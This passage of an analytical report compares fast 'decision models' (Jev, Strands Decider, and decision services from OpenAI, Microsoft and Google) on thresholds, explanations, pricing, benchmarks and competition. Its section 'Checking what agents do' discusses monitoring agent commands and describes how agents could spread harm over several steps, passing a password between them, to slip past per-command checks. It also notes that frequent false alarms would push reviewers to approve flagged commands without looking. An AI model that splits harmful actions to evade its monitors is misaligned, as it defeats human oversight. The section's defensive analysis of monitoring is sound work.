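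A company can solve the problem by setting a separate threshold for each question. It runs the model on tickets with known answers, groups them by stated probability, and finds the point above which each group's accuracy exceeds 1 − c/L. The stated probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as answers with higher probabilities are right more often. For a threshold of 0.80, a few hundred tickets may be enough. High thresholds are harder to check, because the model has to get about 300 tickets in a row right before the company can be 95% confident that the model's accuracy is at least 99%.

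### Decisions without explanations

Sonnet could have added a sentence explaining each label, but Strands Decider can't. A team that receives the wrong ticket might want to know why, and a customer who is refused a refund has more right to an explanation.

Explanations are too cheap for saving money to be a good reason to leave them out. At Haiku's prices, a 40-token explanation costs 0.002 cents. In the earlier example with 5,000 input tokens, Haiku could label a ticket and explain the label for about 0.053 cents, while Strands Decider labels it without an explanation for 0.03 cents. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of a wrong label.

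A better argument is that a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. If the model writes the label before the explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the label. The model may write that it chose billing because the customer mentioned an invoice, when another word in the ticket led to that choice. The explanation can still point the person handling the ticket to a relevant fact, but it is weak evidence about the cause of a mistake.

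A good log can meet much of the need for explanations when developers are looking for mistakes. It should contain the exact state, question and options, the model version, all the probabilities, the threshold, the action and the eventual outcome. A developer can then count how often tickets move from billing to fraud after a person reads them, check whether the problem began with a new model version, and rerun the same decision.

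A developer can also test what influenced a decision by removing the ticket's sentences one at a time. If the probability of billing falls from 0.90 to 0.40 without the sentence about the invoice, that sentence mattered. At 65 milliseconds per decision, testing a ticket of 20 sentences takes 1.3 seconds. The method can miss causes when two sentences give the same information, because removing either one changes little.

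Daly argues that decision models make policy easier to inspect. This is clearest when code applies the company's rule, as in TypeSafe's refund example. Suppose the log shows a 0.97 probability that the customer was charged twice, a 0.94 probability that they want the money back, and a payment made 45 days ago under a 30-day limit. Anyone can see that the refund was refused because the payment was too old. The two probabilities remain unexplained, but a person can check each against the customer's message.

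Confidence scores are a poor substitute for reasons. A probability of 0.50 for billing could mean that the ticket concerns two teams, the customer left out an important fact, the right queue isn't on the list, or the model didn't handle the language well. Each of these problems needs a different response, but the score doesn't show which one occurred. A high score doesn't explain the choice either, since a model can be confident because of a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a customer's name.

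If a customer challenges a decision, the company could use a larger model to explain it, but that model would be giving its own reasons for Strands Decider's choice. For a refused refund, it would be more honest to have a person or a larger model reconsider the case and give the reasons for the new decision.

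## The rival models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Within two months of Jev's release, three much larger companies were selling decision models of their own. OpenAI announced one on 29 September 2026, two days before AWS released Strands Decider 2B. Microsoft followed on 9 October and Google on 11 November. All three offer their models only as online services, so customers pay by the token and send their data to the provider.

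### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI calls its service the Decisions API. An API lets one program send requests to another. Goldstuck (2026) reports in *Decision engines are the next big hype* that OpenAI began with a limited preview, released the service more widely on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October.

The model answers the same three kinds of question as Jev, although OpenAI calls the yes-or-no type a "predicate". According to OpenAI's documentation page *Decisions*, it can score images as well as text against a rubric. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. That is 2.4 times Jev's price, so a million tickets of 3,000 tokens each would cost $300 instead of $126.

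The Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller language models. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the service as up to ten times faster than Luna through the ordinary API. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争*, puts the response time at about 150 milliseconds, so an ordinary Luna call would take about 1.5 seconds.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that a request can contain up to 400 questions, and that customers can have their requests processed in the United States or the European Union. It also describes a trial by Box, which sells document storage to businesses. On 30 insurance certificates, the Decisions API chose the next step about five times as fast as OpenAI's ordinary API, with the same accuracy. Thirty certificates are too few to rule out a meaningful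 difference in accuracy. If the faster service made one extra mistake in every twenty documents, it would have about a one-in-five chance of making no extra mistakes in thirty.

### Checking what agents do

OpenAI's suggested uses include sorting support tickets, moderating content and choosing an agent's next tool. TechCrunch suggested in a 30 September headline, to which Сизов links, that the model could help OpenAI stop its own "swarming" agents. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, already does something similar on a smaller scale, using the Decisions API to score the risk of commands that agents write.

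Such a check could work like the weather example from the Tokyo workshop, with the program asking before each command whether it stays within the agent's task. At 2,000 tokens per check, an agent that runs 200 commands would take 30 seconds longer and cost four cents more, so checking every command is practical.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and the check catches 95% of harmful commands but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million commands, it would flag 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About one alarm in 106 would be real, and a person reviewing them would soon be tempted to approve flagged commands without looking. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful commands through.

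A check on single commands can also miss harm that agents spread over several steps. For example, one agent could copy a password into a file, a second could move the file, and a third could use the password. Each command may look harmless to a model that receives only that command. Adding every agent's records to the state would help, but it would make the state far longer than most of JevBench's inputs. The decision model is therefore most useful alongside other safeguards, such as fixed limits on what each agent can access, which still work when the model's decision is wrong.

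### Microsoft-Decision-1

Microsoft disclosed more about its first model. The company started with Qwen3.5-9B, a larger relative of Strands Decider's base model, and trained it to score answers in a single pass. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) lists the model's intended uses as routing, classification, prioritisation, verification and workflow control.

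Microsoft-Decision-1 copies Jev's interface. According to PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), requests to both models contain "state" and "questions" fields and go to an address ending in "systemone". Both models cost $0.042 per million input tokens. Microsoft's model accepts only text, up to 32,768 tokens, and the company does not release the weights.

Microsoft tested its model on 36 benchmarks with 147,137 questions. It came first with an average accuracy of 83.5%, against 82.3% for Jev, and third on calibration. The 1.2-point gap could be due to chance in which benchmarks Microsoft chose, though with so many questions, chance in which ones the benchmarks contain is unlikely to explain it. If the gap between the two models typically varies by five points from one benchmark to the next, its average over 36 benchmarks has a margin of error of about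 1.6 points. Jev beat Microsoft's model on JevBench, which Microsoft did not choose. PyTorchKR reports a capability score of 70.8 for Microsoft's model on 10 October, compared with 73.5 for OpenAI's and 77.1 for Jev.

Reports differ on the speed of Microsoft's model. Smith writes that it ran 2.5 times as fast as the runner-up, H2O-Lightning-4B. *微软推出 Microsoft-Decision-1 决策模型，基于 Qwen3.5-9B* (杨, 2026) names Quyet-1.0-Large as the runner-up and gives a factor of 4.5. If both figures come from the same test, H2O-Lightning was faster than Quyet, which may have been the runner-up on some other measure. Both reports say that Microsoft's model was 35 times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but Sol is a large model that writes text, so almost any decision model would be much faster.

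*微软新模型底座是阿里Qwen，超六成决策模型都基于Qwen开发* (董) reports a robustness figure that is more useful to a developer. When Microsoft reworded or shuffled the descriptions of the options, its model changed its answer only 1.3% of the time on average. Option order had ruined the yes-or-no answers of open-alternative-jev, which is also from the Qwen family, so the weakness does not come from the base model.

董 also reports on trials inside Microsoft. Researchers at Xbox, its games business, used the model to label more than 10,000 comments from players. Its labels were similar in quality to GPT-6 Sol's, at a two-hundredth of the cost. In a trial on replanning scientific work, the model's scores were 46 times as consistent as a language model's. A language model often picks its words partly at random, so its score can change when the same question is repeated. A decision model has no such random step, but it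 can still give the same wrong score every time, so the 46-fold figure doesn't show that it is more accurate.

Microsoft had planned to move the model to its own base models and OpenAI's, but the successor that Microsoft (2026) announced on 18 November uses Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the same base as AWS's largest first-generation model. Microsoft-Decision-1.1 accepts images and is more than twice as fast as the first version. Its average accuracy was lower, at 78.8%, but this was measured on a new set of 102 benchmarks, so it doesn't mean that the model got worse. The standard price stayed at $0.042. Customers who want their data processed in Europe pay $0.050, or 19% more.

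### Google's Gemini Decision 1

Google entered last, with a model that accepts the widest range of inputs. A request to Gemini Decision 1 can contain up to 256,000 tokens of text, images, audio, video and PDF files. TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1* reports that a request can include up to 1,000 questions, with up to 255 options for a choice. Google charges $0.10 per million input tokens and bills the shared input only once, so an input of the maximum length costs 2.56 cents, compared with $25.60 if it were sent separately with each of 1,000 questions.

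*Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026), Google's announcement, presents the model as making fast, calibrated decisions. It scores the options without writing tokens one by one. *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a response time of 150 to 250 milliseconds, of which 50 to 100 are computation and most of the rest is delay outside the computation. The time is almost the same for a hundred questions as for one. These figures apply to inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the maximum, so developers sending long recordings should measure the speed first.

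Deutscher suggests that a security team could have the model rate antivirus alerts from 1 to 10. Google reports that its model beat Jev and OpenAI's model on seven of nine benchmarks. A week later, Microsoft reported that Decision-1.1 led in seven of nine categories. Each company did well on a test it had designed or assembled, as TypeSafe had in September. Buyers can learn more from a small test on their own data.

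### Switching between models

| Model | Base model | Price per million input tokens | Downloadable weights | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | not disclosed | $0.042 | no | TypeSafe's servers |
| Strands Decider 2B | Qwen3.5-2B | none; the user pays for the computer | yes | a laptop, server or public cloud |
| OpenAI Decisions API | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | no | OpenAI's servers |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | $0.042 | no | Microsoft's cloud |
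| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | $0.042 to $0.050 | none announced | Microsoft's cloud |
| Gemini Decision 1 | not disclosed | $0.10 | no | Google's servers |

Because the requests are so similar, a developer can change provider with little new code, but the numbers returned may not mean the same thing. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, warns that Gemini gives graded answers such as 0.92 to yes-or-no questions, while Jev and OpenAI's model return exactly 1.0 or 0.0. Jev doesn't always do this, since it gave 0.89 and 0.07 in the payout example. Owen's warning still matters, because a program that acts only when the answer equals 1.0 would ignore Gemini's 0.92.

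The "confidence" value hides a similar trap. In k33g (2026), in *Decision models & Wizardry*, a game player runs d1-3B, an open model from the company Liquid AI, on a local machine. An ogre is about to strike, and the model has to pick one of five spells. It gives "shield" a probability of 0.878 but reports a confidence of 0.848. The second number fits this formula exactly:

confidence = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

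Here p is the highest probability and n is the number of options. The formula gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for certainty. A confidence of 0.80 means a probability of 0.84 with five options but 0.90 with two. A developer who sets thresholds based on how serious each kind of mistake is should use the probability. Another provider may calculate confidence differently, even if its field has the same name.

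### Future Shock's test

One of the few comparisons by a customer comes from the AI newsletter Future Shock. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) compares Jev with four newer models: Microsoft-Decision-1, Perplexity Decider, Clef and Clef Flash. The comparison does not include Strands Decider.

The first task was to rank news stories for human review. Future Shock took 220 past stories, including 79 that its editorial process had marked as important, and counted how many of the 79 were in the top half of each ranking.

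| Ranking | Important stories in the top 110 |
|---|---|
| Future Shock's better existing score | 64 |
| Future Shock's other existing score | 57 |
| Perplexity Decider | 56 |
| Jev, from saved responses | 49 |
| Random order (expected) | about 40 |

In a follow-up with 169 of the stories, Future Shock's current scoring rules, which are ordinary code, found 50 of the 59 important stories and Jev 1.14 found 39. The comparison favours the existing methods, because the labels came from Future Shock's own process and the best-scoring method may have used information the models didn't have. Even so, it gave Future Shock no reason to replace its rules.

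Another task gave the models a rule and some facts, and asked whether the facts were enough to reach an answer. In 120 cases they were. Clef Flash was the best at ranking these cases above those with too little information, but it scored them all below 0.5, the threshold Future Shock had chosen beforehand, so it would have rejected every one. A lower threshold might have improved its result, but Future Shock didn't test any others. Jev's ranking was the worst of the five, and it accepted only three of the 120 cases, though it never accepted a case that lacked information.

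The last tests used lists without a correct option, and all four newer models chose "none of these" every time. Zinner then gave them two ways to decline, one for a missing answer and one for insufficient information. All four recognised insufficient information in all 12 cases. When the answer was missing from the list, Microsoft's model and Clef Flash were right 12 times out of 12, Perplexity's nine times and Clef four times. An agent needs this distinction because it should propose new actions when the answer is missing and gather more facts when information is insufficient.

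A perfect result on 12 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 22%. The Jev results also mix saved answers with a partial new run, so they don't all come from one version. For Strands Decider 2B, the most informative test to repeat would be the lists without a correct option, since the model seems to score each option independently.

### One request in four

Decision models received one in four requests on Vercel's AI Gateway in October, according to a figure attributed to the company. If the figure is right, developers were doing more than trying a few examples, at least on that service. But counting requests gives more weight to models that programs call often for small tasks.

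Suppose that 25 of every 100 requests go to a decision model at Jev's price, with 1,000 input tokens each. The other 75 go to GPT-5.6 Sol, with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Per 100 requests, the decisions cost about a tenth of a cent in total and the GPT-5.6 Sol requests cost $2.25. Decision models then handle 25% of the requests but account for about 0.05% of the spending.

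The share also doesn't measure how many customers account for it, since a single program that plays Doom with Jev sends 36,000 requests an hour. The count can understate use too, because it treats a request with 100 questions as one request and excludes anyone who calls a provider directly or runs a model such as Strands Decider at home. Vercel would have to check whether the same customers' text requests fell over time to find out whether decision models are replacing text models or creating new work.

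### Who can compete

The rush of new models bears on a disagreement between Brooker and Almeida. Brooker thinks small models are too cheap to make for the leading AI companies to dominate, while Almeida thinks imitators underrate how hard real intelligence is. Сизов also quotes Almeida as saying that the current crop looks like the work of machine-learning people who want to build a cool architecture, rather than a team devoted to making intelligence useful. Both have a commercial interest in being right, because AWS rents out the computers on which people run open models and TypeSafe sells a closed one.

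Brooker is right that entry is cheap if someone else pays for the base model. 董 reports that 84 of 129 open decision models on Hugging Face, or 65%, started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Even Microsoft started with Qwen, though it switched to Gemma within six weeks. Small developers therefore depend on companies that give away expensive models, but Microsoft's switch suggests that they can replace one supplier with another.

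In an October interview, TypeSafe AI chief executive Almeida argued that the industry pays too much attention to computing power and architecture and too little to defining the task and choosing the data. The experiments with Qwen3.5-4B support this, since training on the wrong mix of examples made that model worse at JevBench than no training. Jev's lead over OpenAI and Microsoft on JevBench in October also suggests that size and money had not been enough to catch up in a few weeks.

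But that lead is weak evidence that TypeSafe has no real competition. Large general models came close to Jev without any decision training, Google reports beating it on most of its chosen tests, and Future Shock found all four newer models better at ranking answerable questions. Almeida admits that Jev's calibration and reliability still need work. Good data may not protect TypeSafe for long either, because AWS has published the training data for its second version, which anyone can now build on.

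The large companies have other advantages, such as existing customers and base models that handle video. Brooker's prediction seems most likely to hold for models that run on the user's own machine. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google don't offer their decision models for local use, so Strands Decider competes there mainly with d1-3B and the many other open models.
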